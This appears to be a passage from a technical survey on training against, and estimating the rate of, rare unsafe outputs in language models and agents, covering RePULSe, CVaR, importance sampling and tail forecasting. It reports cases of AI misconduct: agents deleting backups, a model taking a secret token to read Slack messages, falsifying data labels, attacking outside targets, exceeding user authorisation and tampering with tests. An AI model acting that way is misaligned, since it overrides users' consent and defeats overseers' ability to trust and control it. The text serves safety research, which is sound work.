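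Suppose both actions start with probability 0.001 and the unsafe one ends at 0.000001. If the harmless one also ends at 0.000001, $D$ is zero, and the whole thousandfold fall is consistent with sharpening. If the harmless one ends at 0.0005, $D$ is about −6.2, and nearly all of the fall is specific to the unsafe action. If the harmless one ends at 0.00001, both actions have fallen a hundredfold and the unsafe one a further tenfold.

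These probabilities are too small to measure easily by counting episodes. Developers with access to the weights can instead give the model the text up to the decision, followed by the command, and add up the log-probabilities of the command's tokens. An agent can write the same command in many ways, so developers should score several wordings of each one.

The harmless action needs to match deletion in more than its probability. If moving the log files helps the agent finish the task, training will reward it whenever it appears, and $D$ will be negative even if deletion is never penalised. Chance also affects $D$, because one sampled rollout can greatly change the probability of a rare action. Using several harmless actions and more than one training run would help with both problems.

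Shared weights are harder to deal with because a penalty for deleting backups may make the agent less likely to perform any file operation, including moving logs. Both probabilities then fall, and $D$ understates what the agent has learned. Developers could compare the fall in the probability of deletion with the falls for similar and dissimilar harmless actions. If deletion has fallen about as far as the similar actions and much further than the dissimilar ones, the penalty's effect has probably spread to file operations in general.

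The comparison is most useful when developers repeat it after changing the wording or doing further harmless training. Suppose the agent becomes ten times as likely to delete backups after an update. If the harmless actions have also become ten times as likely, the update has made the whole policy less certain. If only deletion has become more likely, the agent's avoidance of it has worn off, and the agent needs safety training again.

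*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) shows why such a control matters, although its control was the original model rather than a second behaviour. It trained models to stop following certain cues in their prompts, then fine-tuned them for 125 steps on harmless instructions. Cue following rose again, and the Gemma models seemed to lose 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the original model also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning. Subtracting that increase left a relapse indistinguishable from zero in every Gemma model.

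$D$ measures what training has taught the agent, but the expected damage depends on the action's absolute probability. An action with a $D$ of zero may be too rare to matter over a few thousand episodes, while one with a $D$ of −6 may still be too common if the agent runs millions of times and nobody can restore the backups.

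## Training methods that seek out and penalise rare bad outputs

If standard training seldom penalises a rare unsafe output because the policy seldom samples it, one remedy is to sample it on purpose. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe (Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences), does this by training a second model to produce outputs that score badly and making those outputs less likely under the policy. Other methods give extra weight to the worst outcomes or scale penalties by severity, but most of them can still penalise a bad output only if the policy itself produces it.

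### Two losses and a target distribution

RePULSe adds a suppression loss to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss. For a single prompt, the update follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]\;-\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the usual policy gradient, with $b$ the average reward of the other samples for the prompt. The right-hand term lowers the log-probability of outputs from a target distribution $\sigma$, and $\alpha$ is its weight. The target is

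$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly it favours low rewards (here $\beta$ is not a KL weight). Suppose the policy takes an unsafe action with reward −1 once in 10,000 times and a safe action with reward 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 10$, the exponential multiplies the odds of the unsafe action by about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of the target.

Because the target contains $\pi_\theta$, it favours bad outputs that the policy is still fairly likely to produce, and it shifts as the policy learns. In limited tests, a target tied to the starting model did worse, as did one that kept every output below a reward threshold and ignored how bad each one was. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the threshold version gives no guidance when no sample falls below the threshold.

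The simple two-action model from earlier, in which a direct penalty lowers a rare action's probability only like $1/t$, gives a sense of how much this could help. With perfect sampling from the target, the suppression loss gives a small probability $p$ the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -2\alpha\,p\cdot\frac{p\,e^{\beta}}{1+p\,e^{\beta}}$$

While $p$ is well above $e^{-\beta}$, the fraction is close to 1 and $p$ falls exponentially. Below that level the $1/t$ decline returns, but it is $\alpha e^{\beta}$ times as fast as under the direct penalty. With $\beta = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, which are typical of the values that worked, going from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-6}$ takes about 250 units of training time, compared with about 495,000 for the direct penalty. In this model RePULSe still stalls eventually, but at a much lower probability.

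### Training a model to produce bad outputs

Nobody can sample from the target exactly, because that would require scoring every possible output. RePULSe therefore trains a proposal model $q$, which can start as a copy of the policy, to imitate the target. At each step it draws several outputs from $q$ for each prompt and gives output $y_i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)\,e^{-\beta r(y_i)}}{q(y_i)}$$

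scaled so that the weights for a prompt sum to one. The weights correct for outputs that the proposal produces too often or too rarely compared with the target. The same samples train the proposal and supply the suppression loss, while separate samples from the policy supply the ordinary loss.

A proposal that found one kind of bad output and repeated it would leave all the other kinds unpenalised. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the proposal to minimise $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma\,\|\,q)$, which averages over the target's outputs, rather than $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$, which averages over the proposal's own. Suppose the target is half insults and half dangerous instructions, and the proposal writes insults 99.9% of the time. Then $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\sigma)$ is only 0.69 nats, and it would hardly change if the proposal stopped writing instructions completely. $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma\,\|\,q)$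 is already 2.76 nats and grows without limit as the proposal's probability of writing instructions approaches zero.

The proposal can also collapse, much as a policy can. With one simpler training loss, if all the samples for a prompt were identical, the update made that output even more likely, and the proposal could end up producing only that output. Zhao and colleagues chose a loss that subtracts a second term, which cancels the update in this case.

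### What the experiments found

The DistilGPT2 experiment described earlier used the prompt "This man is a", and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The standard algorithms soon stopped lowering the probability of a bad response, but RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training. By the end, a bad response was far less likely with RePULSe than with the standard algorithms, and the average reward was nearly the same.

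Near the end of training, the policy typically produced harmless repetitions such as "member member", while the proposal model produced "member" followed by a vulgar word. So even when the policy looked collapsed, a second model could still find bad outputs similar to its usual ones. This is good evidence that direct penalties lose their effect as the policy improves and that deliberately sampling bad outputs can replace them, although it comes from one prompt and a very small model.

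The larger tests used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold.

| | Smaller test | Larger test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest output | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Bad if below | −5 | −7 |
| Weight of KL penalty | 0.2 | 2 |
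| Random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Test outputs per seed | 50,000 | 10,000 |

Every method used the same number of samples. RePULSe uses half of its samples on the proposal, so it made half as many policy updates as the other methods. It still gave a better trade-off between average return, which includes the KL penalty, and the rate of bad outputs. With the smaller model, the advantage appeared only at low rates of bad outputs.

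One baseline kept the suppression loss but drew its samples from the policy instead of a trained proposal. With unlimited samples, this is the same as subtracting a large extra penalty from the reward of bad outputs. Zhao and colleagues also tested a simpler version of that penalty directly. RePULSe beat both, so its advantage can't come only from penalising bad outputs more harshly.

Sampling from the policy gives a rare unsafe action far too little weight. If the action has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 10$, it makes up about 2% of the target. With five samples per prompt, it appears in about five groups in a million. Its weight in such a group is nearly 1 and can't exceed 1, so its average weight across all groups is about 0.000005, more than 4,000 times too small.

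RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues used an automated method to find a ten-token suffix for each of ten harmful prompts, then drew 1,000 responses and counted the attack as a success if any response was bad. Fewer attacks succeeded against models trained with RePULSe, but ten prompts are too few to say much about how large the effect is.

### How far the results reach

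Both models were small and their outputs short. The tests also can't detect the one-in-a-million failures that motivated the method. Even with all ten seeds combined, the smaller test produced 500,000 outputs per configuration, which would contain an average of 0.5 such failures.

The same reward model guided training and determined which test outputs counted as bad. Zhao and colleagues read samples to choose thresholds that caught mostly egregious outputs, but any harm the reward model doesn't detect would be missing from both the training and the results. If an agent's reward program never checks the backups, for example, the target would give no extra weight to deleting them.

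The KL penalties were strong, and in the larger test the penalty preserved some bad behaviour. With a penalty weight of 2, the best possible policy reduces the odds of an output scored −7 relative to one scored 5 by a factor of only about 400. Zhao and colleagues chose strong penalties so that training would nearly converge on a limited budget. With weaker penalties, ordinary methods that trained for twice as long beat RePULSe. They expect RePULSe to do better than those methods with enough computing time, but haven't shown this for the larger tests.

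Another problem is that a well-behaved starting model gives the proposal few bad outputs to learn from. Entropy collapse may cause the same problem, since a proposal copied from a collapsed policy would start with the same narrow range of outputs. It would be safer to start training the proposal early, while the policy still samples a variety of bad outputs.

A good proposal model is harmful by design, and somebody could steal or leak it. That would matter little for a model that writes insults but a great deal for one that can carry out cyberattacks.

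Long agent episodes would probably make the importance weights unreliable. Suppose the mismatch between proposal and target adds 0.01 per token to the variance of the log-weight, and the log-weights are roughly normal. The effective sample size is then about 37% of the batch size over 100 tokens, but only about two billionths of it over 2,000 tokens, so one sample would nearly always dominate. The proposal policy would also have to actually take the harmful actions, so training would need an isolated copy of the environment.

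### Weighting the worst outcomes

An older approach optimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst fraction $\kappa$ of outcomes, instead of the average over all outcomes. If an agent gets a reward of −100 for deleting a project's backups in one episode in 1,000, and 0 in every other episode, its average reward is only −0.1. Its CVaR is −10 for the worst 1% of episodes and −100 for the worst 0.1%.

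Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard gradient estimate for a batch of $N$ episodes:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa N}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat q}(R_i-\hat q)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where $\hat q$ is the reward that marks off the worst fraction $\kappa$ of the batch. Suppose an unsafe episode earns −1 and a safe one 0. If fewer than $\kappa$ of the episodes are unsafe, $\hat q$ is 0 and each unsafe episode gets a penalty $1/\kappa$ times the usual size. The probability of the unsafe action still falls like $1/t$, only faster, by a factor of 100 when $\kappa$ is 1%. A batch without an unsafe episode gives no penalty at all, whatever $\kappa$ is.

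If more than $\kappa$ of the episodes are unsafe, $\hat q$ is −1 and every term in the sum is zero, so the policy learns nothing. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, since the update also ignores every good episode. They prove that it is very hard for the policy to escape. With 400 episodes per batch, a quarter of them tied for the worst reward, and $\kappa = 5\%$, the chance of escaping within a million steps is below one in ten million.

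Their remedy starts with all the episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones. Meanwhile, a separate sampler learns which conditions are risky and produces more of them. In driving, for example, it could gather more data at dangerous hours. This requires control over the environment, so Zhao and colleagues regard it as unsuitable for language models in general. But developers of agents often have some of this control. Once they know that a full disk is dangerous, for instance, they could start more training episodes with one.

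Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied gradual narrowing to language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They generated batches of responses and updated the model on a shrinking share of each batch, until only the lowest-scoring 20% to 40% were used by the end of training. GPT-2's completions of the most negative movie-review openings then had an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after ordinary training. The "tail" here consists of difficult prompts, so the result provides little evidence about rare responses to ordinary prompts.

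In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy that takes as an input the risk level, meaning the share of worst responses to focus on. On a harmlessness benchmark, the worst 20% of its responses had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with 8.48 for a separate policy trained on the worst 10% and 5.57 for one trained on the worst 90%. So focusing on the tail helps with fairly common failures. But 10% was the strictest level used in training, and a one-in-a-million output makes up only one hundred-thousandth of the worst 10%. Liu and colleagues add that there is no accepted procedure for choosing the level.

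Two other proposals model the tail in more detail. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that the trained policy is no more likely than a reference policy to exceed any given cost. Estimating that distribution from ordinary samples would still miss costs that never appear in them. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which extrapolates the far tail from less extreme losses. That can work when a catastrophe is a larger version of a common loss, as in finance. Extrapolating from slow programs would probably not predict a deleted backup, because it is a different kind of failure.

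### Scaling penalties by severity

Developers can also make worse violations cost more. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. For each sampled response, one score $h$ measures helpfulness and another, $s$, measures compliance with the safety policy. Both lie between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

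A response with $h = 0.9$ receives a reward of 0.9 if it is fully compliant, 0.54 if a minor violation lowers $s$ to 0.6, and 0 if the violation is severe. A refusal that offers useful alternatives might receive 0.6, so training favours it over a violation.

Safe-completion training seems to make failures milder. Yuan and colleagues compared unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risks. Graders rated 42.7% of the unsafe responses from the older model, o3, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. The two models differ in many other ways, but in a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated about a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe after safe-completion training than after training on refusals.

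The scale stops at zero, however, so a catastrophic violation cannot score lower than a severe one. GRPO's normalisation within groups can also cancel the extra penalty for a severe violation, as it does for harsher penalties in general. The reward program can score only responses that the policy produces. The main evaluation drew four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts. That is enough to measure common failures, but a failure that occurs once in a million responses would have only about a 4% chance of appearing.

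### Agents

Safety training for agents still mostly relies on the agent's own samples. *RUBAS* (2026) scores tool-using episodes against rubrics and trains on them with GRPO, using eight episodes per prompt and at most four turns per episode. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) collects the current policy's failed episodes, has the same policy propose repairs, and trains on the repairs that pass a verifier. The agent learns more from each failure because it trains on a corrected version, but the method can only repair failures that appear in the policy's samples.

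Researchers have also begun to apply risk-sensitive objectives to agents. *Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (2026) adds CVaR to the training of web agents and notes that such methods are rare for agents with tools. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure while the agent is running. Before each step, a guard samples several possible outcomes of the planned action, gives the worst ones extra weight, and checks the result against a risk budget for the whole episode. With Llama3-70B, the guard reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in tool results from 45.5% to about 14% without reducing performance on normal tasks. However, it doesn't change the policy, and a handful of samples would usually miss an outcome with a probability of 1%.

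*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) comes closest to deliberate search. It trains an attacker model alongside the agent to write tasks that make the agent behave unsafely. The attacker searches over inputs, whereas RePULSe searches over outputs for a given input. For example, an agent might delete backups only when another program has filled the disk. A proposal model trained on ordinary tasks might never reach that state, because nothing the agent writes would cause it, but an attacker that controls the environment could create it. Because the attacker is also trained with reinforcement learning, it too could collapse onto a few attacks that work and leave other dangerous states untested.

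Searching over inputs isn't enough either if the agent rarely misbehaves even in the dangerous state. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of search complement each other, because a proposal model can look for rare bad outputs on the prompts an attacker has found. In the backup example, the attacker would fill the disk and the proposal model would look for ways the agent might then delete something it shouldn't.

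## Measuring the unsafe outputs that remain in trained models

No training method guarantees that a model will never do anything unsafe, so developers also need to estimate how often a finished model will. If an agent takes an unsafe action with probability $p$ in each episode, and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action in $n$ episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

This is the pass@k formula with unsafe actions in place of correct answers.

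### What a clean test establishes

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test episodes without doing anything unsafe. If its probability $p$ of acting unsafely in an episode were 0.0003, this would happen 5% of the time, and less often if $p$ were higher. The developers can therefore be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 3 in 10,000. In general, $n$ clean episodes give an upper limit of about $3/n$ on $p$ at this confidence level. If the agent then runs a million episodes for customers, as many as 300 unsafe actions would be consistent with the clean test. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean episodes.

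The true rate could be far below the limit, but 10,000 episodes are too few to show that it is. An action with probability $10^{-5}$ has a 90% chance of never appearing in the test, but would happen about ten times in a million deployed episodes. If the probability is $10^{-6}$, the chance of missing the action in the test rises to 99%, and there is still a 63% chance that it happens at least once in those million episodes.

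The limit also applies only if deployment resembles the test. The agent described earlier that avoids deleting backups only by keeping its disk from filling would probably pass the test. If another program fills the disk in 1% of deployed episodes, that agent would delete backups about 5,000 times in a million episodes, far above the test's limit of 300.

### Repeated sampling

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small test can miss. They gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adversarial prompting. For each request, they first took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most likely token. They then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1, and another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

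| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer (%) | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

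Mistakes by the judge could inflate these figures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even for a perfectly safe model. Olmo-3-7B's share of 17.9% makes this less of a worry. If mistakes were equally likely on every answer, that share would mean at most about one mistake in 50,000 answers, far too few to explain 74.0%. But the judge might make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

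The results are good evidence that models can often still give harmful answers after safety training. They don't show whether entropy collapse hid those answers, because Angell and colleagues tested only finished models. Finding out would require measuring the same model's harmful answers before and after its entropy fell, preferably alongside harmless answers that started out equally rare, as in the matched-branch test proposed earlier. None of the studies in this section did this.

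### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from a proposal model, much as RePULSe does in training, and weighting them to correct for the difference. With $k$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_k$ drawn from the proposal $q$, the estimate for a prompt $x$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

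where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the output is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Suppose an unsafe answer has a probability of 0.0001 under the model and 0.5 under the proposal. Each time it appears, it gets a weight of 0.0002. If it appears in 10 of 20 samples, the estimate is $10 \times 0.0002/20$, or 0.0001. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to see it even once on average.

The proposal must be able to produce every unsafe output that the model can. Safe outputs contribute nothing to the sum, so the proposal need not cover them. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so this condition is easy to meet, but a proposal that meets it can still give poor estimates.

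Suppose a model produces two kinds of unsafe answer, each with probability 0.00005. The proposal produces the first kind half the time and the second kind once in a million samples. In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about half the true risk. In the remaining 0.1%, a single sample of the second kind gets a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 500 times the true value. The average over many runs is correct, but almost every run underestimates the risk. A proposal that has itself collapsed onto one kind of unsafe answer would have this problem.

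Angell and colleagues used a less safe version of the same model as their proposal distribution, adjusting it to stay close to the original. Their method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around $10^{-4}$. In a further test on sycophancy and hallucination, the reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour.

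However, the method could be checked only where brute force also found harmful answers, and requests for which it found none were excluded. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method is therefore well supported for probabilities down to about $10^{-4}$, but much less so below that.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had already estimated much smaller probabilities in a simpler setting. They studied transformers with one to four layers that always picked the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. They chose output tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and checked their estimates against more than four billion samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal activity. They still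 wanted better extrapolation methods, because importance sampling only works if it finds at least one example of the rare output, which it may not.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, reduced this problem by training the proposal on a smooth signal that rises as outputs get closer to the rare event, so training could start before anyone had seen an example. They tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could verify independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In one family of events, where a particular token has to appear in the output, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for probabilities below $10^{-7}$, even counting the training of the proposal.

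Estimates for events this rare are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value. One of the failures that motivated the work was an agent deleting a production database, but Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on ordinary text from models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. There may also be no signal that rises smoothly as an agent gets closer to deleting a database.

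### Rewording a request

A precise estimate of how often a model answers one wording of a harmful request can be far off for another wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite.

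The low figure is too small to check by direct sampling, and the high one is the largest of 25. But the difference matters even if the low figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand. If a user picks one of those 26 wordings at random, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 1%, because the riskiest wording alone contributes 0.28/26. Someone who tested only the original wording 10,000 times would probably see no harmful answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, a 2026 paper that estimates rare behaviour without access to a model's weights, also found that results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

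Estimates for many prompts can still help predict the risk from new ones. If a share $s$ of prompts have a harm probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1-(1-s)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $s$ from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and made accurate predictions for the remaining 70%. They appear to have split the rewrites individually. If so, most requests had versions in both parts, which made the test fairly easy.

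### The time until the first failure

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one arrives. If the answers are independent, this time-to-unsafe-sampling, $T$, follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(T > m) = (1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.0001$, the first unsafe answer appears after 10,000 answers on average, but there is a 10% chance that it appears within the first 1,050.

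Davidov and colleagues train a separate model to predict $T$, the number of answers sampled until the first unsafe one, from the prompt, then use a second set of prompts to correct the predictions. They can sample each prompt only a limited number of times, so if no unsafe answer appears, they know only that $T$ is larger than the limit. They therefore set the limits at random before sampling and give more weight to the prompts that get higher limits. With an average budget of 10 answers per prompt, for example, they could sample 1 in 100 prompts 1,000 times each and count each of those as 100 prompts.

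The result is a lower bound that holds for about 90% of new prompts, or another share the user chooses. This guarantee holds even if the answers depend on each other, as they do when an attacker revises a prompt after each refusal. But the guarantee is an average over prompts similar to those used for the correction, so the bound could fail for nearly every prompt of a rare dangerous type. A bound that fails for one prompt in ten would help set usage limits for a chatbot, but it is too weak for irreversible actions.

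### Forecasting from smaller tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how bad the worst of many prompts will be from a much smaller set. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour, and convert it to a score:

$$\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly as $\psi$ increases. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

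Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.0001, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 0.001. The negative log-probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast elicitation probability is about 0.006 for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 0.02 for the riskiest of 100,000.

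The main tests used prompts that a model had written to extract dangerous chemical and biological information. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and forecasts for the worst single prompt were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

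Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute but is only a proxy for the chance of any harmful answer. The forecast also depends heavily on the ten riskiest prompts in the sample. It can't predict a failure that needs a state none of the test prompts produces, such as a full disk, because that failure doesn't affect the scores.

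A newer method, described in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolates across models instead of prompts. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mix the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant, and measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request as they increase the original model's weight. Once the compliance rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the rate for the original model alone. For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time when the original model's weight is 70%, 1% at 80% and 0.1% at 90%, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

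Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that Qwen had refused 100 times in a row, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts. The test measures how well the method ranks requests, so it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used the less safe variant as the proposal without adjusting it to stay close to the original model, an adjustment Angell and colleagues had made. The straight line was observed in one small model, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

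### Measured rates in agents

The methods above have mostly measured chat or plain text, but developers and outside testers published several rates for agents in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model continue it, while another language model simulated the tool replies.

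A monitor then rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, a rate of 0.063%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a rate of 0.135%. In one case, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

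At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 such flags. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, the level for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. By the $3/n$ rule, each model's rate of severity-4 flags is below about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow up to 55 in a million tasks.

The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does, so the true gap between the models could be smaller than the measured gap. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, although excluding those cases hardly changed the measured gap. The two models differ in their pretraining data and in how OpenAI graded them during reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effects of lower entropy and better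 safety training.

Simulations of this kind have a fairly good record for common failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often ChatGPT would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with real use after release. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. These differences are harder to avoid for agents, whose tools depend on files and services that keep changing.

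OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Two outside groups tested Astra in invented situations designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it a simulated research task on model welfare, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 100 runs would have an 84% chance of finding no falsification. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because Astra often mentioned that it was being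 tested.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar effect of wording on ordinary tasks, such as cleaning up a folder. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond what the user had authorised in 0.0% of scenarios when the prompt included a declaration about consent, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed it. The reported statistics fit 13 failures in 76 paired scenarios. If the sample was 76 scenarios, the true rate with the declaration could still be almost 4%.

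A fall in the overall rate can also hide rarer kinds of failure that haven't become less common. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared how eight models responded to faults during coding tasks in two settings. The number of runs with an unsafe request fell from 167 of 8,868 (1.88%) in the first setting to 30 (0.34%) in the second. Nearly all of the fall came from fewer attempts to guess or read credentials, while the number of runs that inserted code into the tests stayed at five. These figures include requests that the environment refused, so they overstate how often the agents did damage.

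Unsafe behaviour can become more common from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, that model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

All of these rates are for failures common enough to count directly. Importance sampling could in principle estimate the rates of rarer ones, and Angell and colleagues outline how it might work over several turns. However, long episodes would probably make the importance weights unreliable, as they would for RePULSe. The test would also need a realistic simulation of how users and tools respond to actions the real agent almost never takes, and recordings of normal use contain few examples of those responses.
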